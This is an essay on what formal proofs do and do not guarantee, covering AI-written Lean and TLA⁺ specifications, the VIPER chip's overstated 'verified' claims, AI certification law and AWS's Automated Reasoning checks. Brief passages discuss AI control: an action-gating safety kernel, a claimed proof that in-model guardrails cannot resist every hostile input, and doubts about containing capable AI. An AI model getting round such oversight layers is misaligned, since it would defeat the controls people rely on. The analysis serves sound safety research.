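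The check doesn't help when the hypotheses can be satisfied but the conclusion is too weak. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a closed, bounded, non-empty set of real numbers reaches a maximum. In a faithful translation, the conclusion is that there is a point x in the set with f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If "there is an x" and "for every y" are swapped, the conclusion is only that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. The two statements contain nearly the same symbols, and a proof checker accepts a proof of either.

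Tolmach and Klaus cite two further studies with similar findings. In one, an AI agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean but translated them faithfully only 60.5% of the time. In the other, AI models wrote specifications for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Some specifications left out necessary assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs, and some rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures, so having a second AI review the specification helps but isn't enough. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is funding tools for this kind of audit.

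### Models that do not match the code

A correct specification doesn't help much if the proof is about the wrong program. When an AI reads a program and rewrites it in a formal language, the proof applies to the rewritten version. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests how well AIs do this for real systems in which many processes or computers act at once. The AI writes a model in TLA⁺, a language that Amazon, Microsoft and other companies use to check such systems.

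According to Tolmach and Klaus, researchers asked Claude to write a specification of how Etcd, a database that runs on several computers, keeps its copies consistent. Etcd uses a published method called Raft, and Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Claude's version passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading AI models, specifications scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code.

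A smaller discrepancy appeared in a model of ZooKeeper, which also coordinates groups of computers. The real program keeps only each computer's latest vote, but the AI's model kept the earlier ones too. Suppose three computers are electing a leader, who needs two votes to win. A and B vote for Ann, C votes for Carl, and then A switches to Carl. Carl now has two votes and Ann has one in the real program, but both have two in the model.

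The error in the ZooKeeper model could cause a false alarm, because the model allows a double election that the program doesn't. Leaving out something the program does is worse. If the model omits what the program does when a message gets lost, somebody can prove that the system is safe without ever considering lost messages. In the first section's terms, such a model is too narrow to be a sound overapproximation.

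Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code mechanically, with fixed rules based on a precise definition of the programming language. If a rule is wrong, correcting it repairs every translation that used it. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. Working on compiled code, as Anthropic and Theorem did, goes further because the proof is about the instructions themselves and needs only a model of the processor and the operating system. Many proofs can share that model, so it is worth checking very carefully, but a mistake in it could undermine all of them.

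### Bugs outside the proof

Engineers knew before AI wrote any proofs that verified software can fail when something its proof relies on is wrong. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. They found none in the verified protocols. Most were in the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. Experts had spent years on these systems, so the lack of bugs in the verified protocols is strong evidence that proof works, and the location of the bugs shows that testing should focus on the connecting code, the specifications and the tools.

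The recent post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog kirancodes, describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow, a kind of memory error, in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on. The proof about zlib remained correct, but an attacker could exploit an overflow in the runtime just as they could exploit one in zlib. This is a good argument for proofs about whole compiled programs, because those proofs have to cover the runtime too.

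### Why the Riemann hypothesis is different

The most famous AI-written proof of 2026 is far longer than most software proofs but much less open to misunderstanding. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He published about 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper.

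Ten million lines more or less make no difference to a reader who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, because the statement is short. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes complex numbers as inputs:

for every s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

Mathematicians had agreed on this statement long before Claude existed, so nobody needed an AI to spell out what they wanted to prove. Its premise can also be satisfied, unlike the one in the 3ˣ = 5 example. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude* quotes the Clay Mathematics Institute, which notes that people have already checked the first ten trillion solutions. There is no model gap, because the zeta function is itself a mathematical object and has no physical gauge that could stick.

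On the day of the announcement, number theorists still had to confirm that the theorem at the end of the code was Riemann's, Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reported. That means reading the final statement and the definitions it relies on, a tiny part of the 17 million lines. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that the Mathlib Initiative independently reviewed the code and reached the same conclusion.

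The trusted base still matters, as the Lean bugs of July showed, but having several independently written kernels makes an undetected flaw less likely.

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he didn't yet understand the proof but trusted it because the computer is "way pickier than I am". That attitude is reasonable for the Riemann hypothesis, but it would be a poor one for a manager who hasn't read the specification of a verified payment system, because even a correct proof doesn't show that the specification describes what we want the system to do.

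### "Formally verified software"

Alperen Keles, who researches software testing, thinks people should abandon the phrase "formally verified software" as soon as possible because of what it leads people to assume. He wants them to say instead which properties of which program have been verified. Keles is otherwise very optimistic about formal verification and agrees that AI has made it mainstream.

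The phrase "formally verified" used to be less misleading. When researchers called seL4 a verified kernel, others could assume that the properties were worth proving, because the work took years, a researcher's reputation depended on it, and reviewers and other engineers examined the result closely. Even so, Keles notes, such systems had bugs. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of software in the world tenfold and the amount of "formally verified software" a thousandfold. These figures aren't meant literally, but reviewers clearly can't give each new proof the attention that seL4 received.

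Keles also trusts a stranger's bug report more than a stranger's claim to have verified something, because anyone can rerun a test that found a bug. A mistake in the specification, the model or the checker can invalidate a proof without any visible sign. The false "safe" verdicts of neural-network verifiers were hard to notice for the same reason.

Kleppmann and Keles disagree less than their titles suggest. Kleppmann expected from the start that the challenge would move to defining the specification, which he said still takes expertise but is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. That comparison was fair in 2025, but if nobody writes proofs by hand any more, the realistic alternative to writing a careful specification is to let the AI write it and not read it. Keles's longer description is useful because people can at least learn from it what they would have to read.

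Anthropic's announcement mostly passes Keles's test. It says that Claude proved "security properties in the compiled code" of the libraries, and Keles praises it for stating its limitations and trusted base. Its opening lines are looser, calling for ways to prove that code is "free of bugs" and saying that formal verification "could provide this guarantee". The project's specifications covered crashes and memory, but a program can have many other bugs.

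Newspapers use the broad version too. In *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article, Metz writes that AI can, at least in theory, prove that an application has no bugs. One of his interviewees, Clark Barrett, helped create Reluplex and now runs a start-up that verifies software with AI. Readers who get further into the article will have a fair picture, because it adds that someone must first specify how the application should behave and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong.

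### Proofs about the AI itself

None of these proofs is about Claude's behaviour. Claude could be untrustworthy and still produce a valid proof that a library doesn't crash, which is why a checker is used. Engineers could also prove that the software running an AI model never makes a memory error, and the model could still give someone dangerous advice. What the model says depends on the billions of learned numbers that the software uses in its calculations, and no one has a formal specification of good advice.

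A system called FlashProve produces cryptographic proofs about the model itself, but they show that a particular language model wrote a particular reply, not that the model is safe. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that a customer can use them to detect a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, and an outside evaluator can confirm that the model on sale is the one it tested. The researchers tried FlashProve on a model with 400 billion parameters, thousands of times the size of the largest network in this year's verification competition. The proof for a prompt and reply of about 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, takes up 18.78 megabytes, and a computer can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing a proof still takes about 72 times the normal amount of computing per graphics chip.

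FlashProve can operate at this scale because the property it proves doesn't depend on what the reply says. If the model explains how to poison a reservoir, FlashProve can prove that the explanation is authentic. "Provable inference" is an accurate name, but a customer could easily take it to mean "provably safe AI".

The system exists as a paper, a formal protocol in Lean and running code, and its developers are also careful not to promise that the three agree. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand, and the developers supply a visual tool to make that easier.

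Hatfield-Dodds, the critic of Guaranteed Safe AI, supports using verified software where it works. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he questions how far such software can contain a capable AI. Some researchers hope to stay safe by building only tools, which answer questions and don't act. Hatfield-Dodds replies that somebody will ask the tool what a robot should do next, turn the answer into commands and run the process in a loop. Even if every component of that program were proven never to crash, the robot would still do whatever the model suggested.

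## The VIPER microprocessor and its buyers

In the late 1980s the British Ministry of Defence brought VIPER to market, a microprocessor for safety-critical equipment. Its promoters said it was formally verified, meaning that mathematicians had proved the design correct, but parts of the proof were unfinished and others didn't exist. In 1991 a company that had licensed the technology sued the ministry over the claim. VIPER is not known to have caused an accident, and nobody had found an error in its design by the time the case collapsed. The harm was commercial, since the company had spent money relying on an overstated claim.

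### Why the ministry wanted a proof

John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed VIPER at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a defence laboratory in Malvern. The name stands for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. Cullyer explains in *Hardware integrity* that the laboratory distrusted ordinary microprocessors because manufacturers documented the instructions imprecisely and changed the design while a chip was on sale. Two chips with the same part number could behave differently.

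MacKenzie (1996) reports in *Knowing Machines* that a government advisory council suggested in 1986 that proof should eventually be mandatory for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people.

The designers kept VIPER simple so that people could reason about it. It has few instructions and stops if it encounters an illegal instruction, an unexpected arithmetic overflow or a memory that doesn't respond in time. A later version, VIPER 1A, can work in pairs that halt when their results differ. Pairing protects against the breakdown of one chip, but if the design itself is wrong, both chips make the same mistake and the comparison doesn't detect it. The proof was meant to rule out such design mistakes.

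### Four descriptions of one chip

RSRE described VIPER at four levels. The top-level specification defines what each instruction does to the memory and registers that a programmer sees. The major-state machine divides each instruction into phases, such as fetching it or reading from memory. The block model shows the main components, including the arithmetic unit, and how they connect. The gate-level design is detailed enough to manufacture from.

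If each description correctly implements the one above it, the gate-level design does what the top-level specification requires. The argument fails if any of these links is missing. The table shows what Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt found for each link in a review for NASA. They interviewed the designers in April 1989, and NASA published their report in July 1991.

| Link | How people checked it | Result |
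|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification to major-state machine | Proof by hand, then by machine | Proved, after corrections |
| Top-level specification to block model | Proof by machine | Unfinished |
| Block model in one language to block model in another | Translation by hand | Not proved |
| Block model to gate-level design | Simulation | Not proved |
| Gate-level design to physical chip | Tests of chips | Cannot be proved |

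The original plan was to link the major-state machine to the block model, but this ran into technical problems, so the verifiers tried to link the top level directly to the block model instead. The only finished proof therefore leads to the major-state machine, which is no longer part of the argument for the chip.

### What the machine proof covered

RSRE hired Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge to do the upper proofs with HOL, a program that makes every step of a proof explicit. Cullyer had proved the first link by hand in three weeks. Cohn's proof of the same link took six months and more than a million steps, and she published it in January 1987 as *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor*.

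Her work showed that Cullyer's proof couldn't have been right, because the major-state machine contained mistakes. In one, the check for illegal instructions tested the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched, so an illegal instruction would have passed its own check.

The corrected proof does not show that VIPER's arithmetic unit works correctly. Cohn points out in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that both descriptions use the same expression for the unit, so the proof does not depend on what the unit does. The two descriptions would still match if the expression were wrong and VIPER added 2 and 2 to make 5. Cohn wrote that nobody could usefully call VIPER "verified" on the basis of this proof alone.

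The block model does include the arithmetic, but RSRE had supplied the model partly as a diagram. Cohn had to turn the diagram into logic, guessing some connections from the names of the lines. In her first attempt, she swapped two names. HOL accepted this version, and she derived plausible results from it before she happened to notice the mistake.

She then worked out what the block model does for every instruction, which took several million steps. What remained was to prove that these results match the top-level specification. Addition shows what that involved. VIPER adds two 32-bit words, which we can treat as numbers r and m between 0 and 2³² − 1. The block model adds them and keeps the lowest 32 bits. The top-level specification first extends each word by copying its leading bit, which adds 2³² to the number if that bit is 1. Its sum is therefore

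r + m + k·2³², where k is 0, 1 or 2

Keeping the lowest 32 bits means taking the remainder after division by 2³², so the extra term disappears and the two results agree. For other instructions the agreement was much harder to see, and HOL had no library of facts about bit strings for proving it. Cohn stopped in May 1988, partly because finishing would have taken a lot of work that held little research interest. She gave her results to the designers, who looked through them and found no obvious errors.

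Even a finished proof would not have covered some of VIPER's safety features. The top-level specification doesn't mention resetting the processor or stopping when the memory fails to respond, so Cohn had to assume that neither happens while an instruction is running. The proof could therefore have succeeded even if the block model handled resets wrongly.

### Intentions and chips

Cohn also described two limits that more work on the proof couldn't remove. Nobody can prove that a formal specification captures a designer's intention, because the intention exists in the designer's mind. A chip is a physical object, which people can observe and measure but not derive from axioms. A proof connects two descriptions, one of the intention and one of the chip, and either may be inaccurate. These limits are the specification gap and the model gap in the water tank example. They were a practical concern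 for VIPER, since Cohn had found errors in both of the upper descriptions.

The chips did not contain those errors, Cohn explained, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. If a mistake in the formal description doesn't reach the chip, there is little reason to expect that correcting the description would improve the chip. She therefore asked how much security such a proof added. She guessed, while noting that this was not an expert opinion, that for very hazardous uses a design verified only at an abstract level did not yet seem significantly safer than any other.

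She meant this as an argument for more research. She praised the designers for planning a proof from the start and for writing specifications that others could examine. She wanted manufacturers and verifiers to share one language so that they would all work on the same design.

### The review for NASA

*Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) examined the whole chain, including the lower part that Cohn had not tried to prove. RSRE had compared the block model with the gate-level design by a method it called intelligent exhaustion, which tests a circuit with some inputs marked "unknown". For example, a 32-input gate might output 1 only if all of its inputs are 1. Testing every combination would take about 4.3 billion runs. But if one input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the others are, so 32 tests with a single 0 and the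 rest unknown, plus one test with all 1s, cover every combination.

This is as good as a proof if the tests cover every case. RSRE used more than 6,000 patterns on VIPER but never proved that they covered every case. The method also works badly for addition, where almost every input can affect the result. Checking the carry from an n-bit adder takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, which is 64 for 4 bits and 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore tested the arithmetic unit in eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the assembled unit. The simulations still found errors in early designs that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed.

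Brock and Hunt also found a gap in the specification of arithmetic. According to VIPER's informal description, the processor stops if an addition of positive or negative numbers overflows. The formal specification describes only strings of bits, without defining which numbers they represent, so a programmer could not use it to prove that a program computes a + b.

A report from Computational Logic concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", although engineers had simulated it extensively and checked it informally. The company was developing its own verified processor, and the report often compares VIPER unfavourably with it. That is a reason to treat the conclusion with caution, but Cohn, whose work RSRE had paid for, had reached a similar one. Cullyer, who had by then left RSRE, wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft.

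Kershaw, the project leader, contributed a foreword. He thought intelligent exhaustion was sound but depended too much on human diligence, and said RSRE had replaced it with a new method. In August 1989, that method confirmed the low-level design of VIPER 1A, except for the circuits that compare the paired chips. RSRE was also paying for a second gate-level design in a different technology, to guard against design software and manufacturing faults below the level that any proof reached. In June 1990 it published a new specification, Pygott's *Formal Specification of the VIPER Microprocessor in HOL*. Brock and Hunt admired the project and thought later projects could overcome its problems.

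### What the sellers said

From early on, the claims went further than this work supported. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip" and said its design had been proved correct. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, dates the magazine's coverage to 16 October 1986, three months before Cohn published her first proof. At that point the only proof of the upper levels was Cullyer's, which was about a faulty description.

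Cullyer and Pygott began their May 1987 paper by saying that they had used formal methods to prove that the gate-level designs met the specification. Later in the paper, they made clear that part of the chain of proof was still under construction. The advertising repeated the claim without this qualification. In December 1987 a brochure claimed that VIPER was the first microprocessor on sale to have a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". RSRE used the same words on the registration form for a symposium in September 1988, four months after Cohn had stopped work on the proof without finishing it.

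As late as 1989, the abstract of Kershaw's *Dependable systems using 'VIPER'* said that "a complete chain of proof exists" from the gate-level designs to the specification. In his foreword for NASA, Kershaw wrote that the proof was incomplete in several areas.

Cohn distinguished between two of the advertisements. One claimed a proof about "the chip", which might only be careless, since readers may take that to mean the design. The other, from a different company, said that the gate-level design had been "proven to conform" to the specification. She wrote that this could be called false, because no formal proof had come near the gate level. She wanted anyone using the word "verified" to say which descriptions the proof connects and under what assumptions, much as Keles now asks people to replace the phrase "formally verified software".

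### Charter's suit

The December 1987 brochure came from Charter Technologies, the company that later sued. Charter, a small firm in Worcester, put much of its limited capital into VIPER. It held licences to sell a prototyping system and the software customers would need to program the chip. *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) relays a Computer Weekly article that dates the main licence to January 1988. MacKenzie also dates the contract to 1988, but a later newspaper report gives 1987. Charter expected the proof to set VIPER apart from every other processor on the market, and had told its own customers that the proof existed.

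RSRE received Cohn's critical report in May 1988, but Charter said RSRE did not show it the report until mid-1989. Marconi, which made prototype chips, said in July 1990 that it still had not seen her report or the NASA review. It also said the ministry had cancelled a meeting about what anyone could guarantee for VIPER.

Teknis, the only civilian customer, was building a signalling and level-crossing system for Australia's national railway, a project worth 12 million Australian dollars. It learned of the criticism about 18 months after it started work with the chip, then asked for assurances and threatened legal action of its own. Of the chip's uses, this one came closest to endangering the public, because the processor was meant to control railway crossings and by 1991 the Australians would have found it difficult to switch to another.

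According to an Independent article reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), Charter issued a writ against the Ministry of Defence in January 1991. The company alleged that the ministry had negligently misrepresented the chip's capabilities and likely market, and said it had wasted money, staff and time because nobody had proved the design. The ministry denied this and required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for its legal costs. Charter stopped trading on 2 May and gave up the case before a judge heard it. The company was due to go into liquidation on 4 June.

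On 23 May Kenneth Carlisle, the under-secretary for defence procurement, told Parliament that there was a "debate among theoreticians" about how far VIPER had been proved, and that it was still the best processor available for safety-critical use. He added that the ministry was not using it in any safety-critical system (Hansard, 1991).

It is hard to say how much of Charter's loss came from the claim of proof. MacKenzie gives other reasons for VIPER's poor sales: engineers preferred processors whose bugs they already knew, the chip was too slow and simple for many jobs, and government policy did not allow the ministry to require its use. Charter's managing director, Digby Dyke, also blamed the ministry for not renewing unrelated contracts. A completed proof might not have saved the company. But Charter still had false assurance, even though the chip may have been good, because it decided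 to invest when the evidence for VIPER's main selling point was much weaker than it believed.

### What counts as a proof

MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that a court would one day have to decide what a mathematical proof is. Charter's case came close to fulfilling that prediction, though a judge might have decided the case on narrower grounds, such as what RSRE had told the company. The ministry's defence was confidential, so its argument is unknown.

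Computer scientists had already been arguing about the question for more than a decade. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published an attack on program verification, which MacKenzie quotes at length. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work, exposing mistakes. Nobody does this for the proof of a program, they said, because it is long and too dull to read, so people can only believe it blindly or not at all.

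Verification researchers replied sharply. One wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that nobody should decide the matter "by a general election". Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of mathematical methods in programming, called the article "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". But he conceded that long formal proofs are unconvincing, and wanted short ones that people can understand.

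VIPER gave both sides some support. People could read Cullyer's hand proof, but it took a machine to reveal that it was wrong. The machine missed Cohn's swapped line names, which a person found by reading the description.

After Charter's case ended, Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, used the idea of proof as a social process to defend the claim about VIPER. He argued that if only fully formal derivations count, most of mathematics is unproven, and that the standards of mathematicians and engineers are good enough. This is a fair defence of informal proofs like the short argument about addition above, which would satisfy any mathematician. But VIPER's harder instructions had no such argument, only an inspection that had found nothing obviously wrong. The social process also depends on other people reading the proof, and outsiders could not have checked the gate-level part of the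 chain, because the manufacturers kept those designs secret and RSRE had not published its analyses of them.

In September 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that people can prove theorems about a program as an abstract object, but can learn only from experience how a physical machine running it behaves. Kershaw accepted this in his foreword to the NASA report, writing that strictly speaking nobody can claim a "proof" of any physical device. He presented it as a difference between hardware and software, but software runs on hardware, so the same limit applies to what a program does in use.

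Fetzer's objection applies to every chip ever made, but Cohn, Brock and Hunt had also found gaps that further proof could have closed. The ministry treated the two criticisms as one in 1990 when it replied that "nothing can be described as absolutely fail safe". That was true, and would have been even if RSRE had proved every link, so it did not explain why the publicity described unproved links as proved.

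On 5 April 1991, three months after Charter's writ, the ministry published a much more careful interim standard for safety-critical software. The ministry defined a formal proof as a sequence of formulas in which each follows from earlier ones or from the axioms. It also allowed a "rigorous argument" of the kind mathematicians publish, but said that this "is not a Formal Proof and is no substitute for it". By these definitions, Cohn had given VIPER one formal proof, and the rest of the chain was at best rigorous argument.

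MacKenzie expected later disputes to move on to the rules of logic, such as the rule that anything follows from a contradiction, which some logicians reject. Instead, the 2026 disputes over libcrux and AI-written proofs have been about specifications and coverage, like Cohn's criticisms.

Some sellers now describe such work more modestly. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) announces a formal proof for a processor that Microsoft created. The proof covers all possible executions, not just those up to a certain length, but lowRISC presents it as an addition to other tests and says that nobody should rely on a single verification technique.

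## Certificates as grounds for deployment in law and in product sales

When Charter Technologies invested in VIPER, no law specified how much weight it should give the claim of proof. A law can do that by attaching legal rights to a certificate, which here means written confirmation that a product has met a standard. In 2025, California considered a bill that would have shielded certified AI systems from most lawsuits over injuries. Neither California nor the European Union requires a formal proof, but either could come to accept one. Companies already use the language of proof to sell AI safeguards.

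### How California's bill lost its liability shield

Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, would have had California's attorney general appoint private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs, to certify AI models and applications. Meeting the standards would be voluntary, and McNerney's office presented legal protection as the reward. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version of the bill would have given anyone sued over an injury or property damage caused by an AI system a defence if an MRO had certified the system at the time. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

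The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. Companies would have a reason not to look for problems, since nobody could show that they had caused harm on purpose if they didn't look.

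Supporters argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate, and that independent experts could keep the standards up to date. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become an MRO itself. The committee worried that MROs competing for clients would lower their standards, and noted that each applicant would audit its own independence from the industry.

The Consumer Attorneys of California questioned the need for the liability shield. Courts already consider whether a defendant acted reasonably and can take compliance with a good standard into account. A meaningful certificate would therefore help a careful developer without any new law, so the shield would matter most when the standard was poor.

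The legal effect of a certificate shrank as the bill went through the legislature.

| Version | Who certifies or audits | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private MROs, designated by the attorney general | A defence for anyone sued, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The same | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
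| January 2026 | "Independent verification organizations", designated by a new state commission | No protection listed |
| Signed in September 2026 | Auditors designated by the Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

McNerney agreed to the first change in April 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the amended version, in which the presumption covered only developers, so a company that ignored safety problems in its cars would have lost its defence. By January 2026 the official summary, the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), no longer included the protection, although its estimate of court costs still mentioned the old presumption.

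Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set out how AI auditors can qualify for designation. Developers don't have to hire a designated auditor, and the state does not endorse any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could do roughly this without the law.

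An auditor may accept payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Even under this rule, auditors have some incentive to please their clients. Rif Saurous, who works for the auditing nonprofit METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

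On 18 November a panel convened by Newsom recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning evaluations to them. The panel also wants independent testing and verification to be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are still proposals, because legislators can't introduce new bills until they return on 7 December. Meanwhile, Newsom has told state agencies to implement SB 813 faster.

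### Presumed conformity in Europe, and a gap in Britain

The software trade group BSA objected that SB 813 might lead California away from international standards. The EU's AI Act gives such standards more legal weight than SB 813 does. Under Article 40, authorities presume that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements if it follows a harmonised standard. A standard is harmonised if European standards bodies wrote it at the European Commission's request and the EU has listed it in its Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, so following a standard for record-keeping supports no presumption about accuracy.

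Unlike the early versions of SB 813, which dealt with compensating injured people, the European presumption deals with compliance with the Act. High-risk systems still need human oversight and monitoring after they go on sale, and Article 82 lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Following standards does let companies skip an outside check in one area, biometrics. Under Article 43, makers of certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can carry out the assessment themselves if they have fully applied the relevant standards. Otherwise, they must bring in an independent assessor.

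Britain has no law of either kind for frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten gaps in the country's safeguards. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

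The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, with legal powers to require independent verification and to delay or prohibit deployment. It also lists the lack of "safety-proof evidence" before release as a gap. The Society for Computers & Law describes this evidence as a mandatory safety assessment that independent experts would examine, although the phrase sounds like a demand for formal proof.

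### If a proof were enough

Some researchers have suggested that regulators could ask for formal proofs. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that each kind of risk stays below a threshold, with one in 100,000 as an illustrative threshold for a major global threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. It would accept formal verification as one kind of evidence, alongside behavioural tests, research on models' internal workings, and evidence about security and emergency planning. It also notes that few examples of formal guarantees exist for frontier systems. In its first plan for Safeguarded AI, ARIA went further, hoping for an international agreement to run frontier AI only behind gatekeepers.

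Suppose a regulator treated a proof as sufficient by itself, and a developer proved a bound equal to the legal threshold of one in 100,000. If the proof's assumptions were as doubtful as those in the first section's example, the overall risk could still be about one in a thousand. The developer would have met the legal requirement even though the risk could be a hundred times the threshold.

The effect on injured people depends on how much weight the law gives the certificate. In the earlier example, a self-driving car obeyed a proven rule but crashed because of its worn tyres. If an MRO had certified the car's software based on the proof, the March 2025 version of SB 813 would have protected everyone involved, unless somebody had acted intentionally. Under the May 2025 version, the injured driver could have overcome the presumption with evidence about the brakes, but would first have had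 to find out what the proof assumed. Under the law as signed, a court would consider both an audit based on the proof and the evidence about the tyres.

Defenders of formal methods could fairly argue that a written assumption helps an injured driver, because the court can check whether it held. The assumption must be public for this to work. SB 813 requires designated auditors to report summaries of their standards and methods each year, but not to publish the assumptions behind a particular audit.

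### What Amazon's checks prove

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a safeguard called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a customer's rules. AWS's launch announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), said that the checks provide "a verifiable proof" that an answer is accurate. The checks work in two steps, and the proof covers only the second.

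In the first step, a language model translates the conversation into logic, using variables that describe the customer's business. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the examples isFullTime, which is true or false, and tenureMonths, a whole number. In the second step, a program checks the translated answer against the rules. Suppose a company's rule for parental leave is:

eligible if and only if isFullTime is true and tenureMonths ≥ 12

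An employee tells a chatbot that she joined two years ago and worked full-time until last spring, and asks whether she can take leave. The language model reads her message and sets isFullTime to true and tenureMonths to 24. The program then looks for a case in which the rule and these two values hold but she isn't eligible. No such case exists, which proves that she is eligible if the values are right, so the chatbot says yes. The logic is correct, but isFullTime should be false because she now works part-time, so the answer is wrong.

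AWS acknowledges this weakness in its technical documentation and tells customers to test the rules and the translation separately. It says the variable descriptions are the most important factor in translation accuracy, and warns against policies that require the translation step "to compute or interpret a value", such as rules for a valid password, which it says are better handled by ordinary code. A description saying that isFullTime refers to the employee's current hours might have prevented the mistake about parental leave.

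AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance" in the same sentence. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure in June and recommended the feature to firms in finance, healthcare and law. The figure is a success rate, not something the program has proved, and "up to" suggests that it is the best result rather than the average.

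The wording also doesn't specify which mistakes the figure counts. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct, and a checker approves 99% of the correct ones, or 891. The advertised figure could describe this checker whether it also approves one of the 100 wrong answers or 20 of them. If it approves one, customers can rely on its approval almost completely, but if it approves 20, about one approved answer in 46 is wrong.

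Amazon researchers report a more useful number in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless and colleagues, 2025). Their method achieved more than 99% soundness on their benchmarks, meaning it very rarely declared an invalid statement valid. When correctness matters most, the method translates a text several times and compares the results. This is a good precaution, although an ambiguous text could cause the same error in every translation.

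A checker this accurate would be valuable to many companies. But the launch announcement also described automated reasoning tools as "not guessing or predicting accuracy", which is true only of the program that checks the logic, not of the language model that tells it what to check. A hospital that thought the proof covered both might stop having staff review the answers.

### A safety kernel and a theorem about guardrails

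Sellers can also cite a proof that other safeguards can fail. In 2026 ARYA Labs, co-founded by IBM's former chief AI officer Seth Dobrin, announced an "Unfireable Safety Kernel", a separate process that must approve every consequential action an AI agent takes. The agent can't start without it. The press release, EIN Presswire's *The Ex-IBM Chief AI Officer Who Left in 2022*, calls the kernel a "verified enforcement layer". It argues that controls inside an AI system are inadequate, citing a proof that no finite set of "in-model guardrails" can withstand every hostile input.

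That proof comes from Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let C be a program that checks proofs and returns 1 when it accepts one. The theorem says that for any such checker there is a true statement T with

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every proposed proof p

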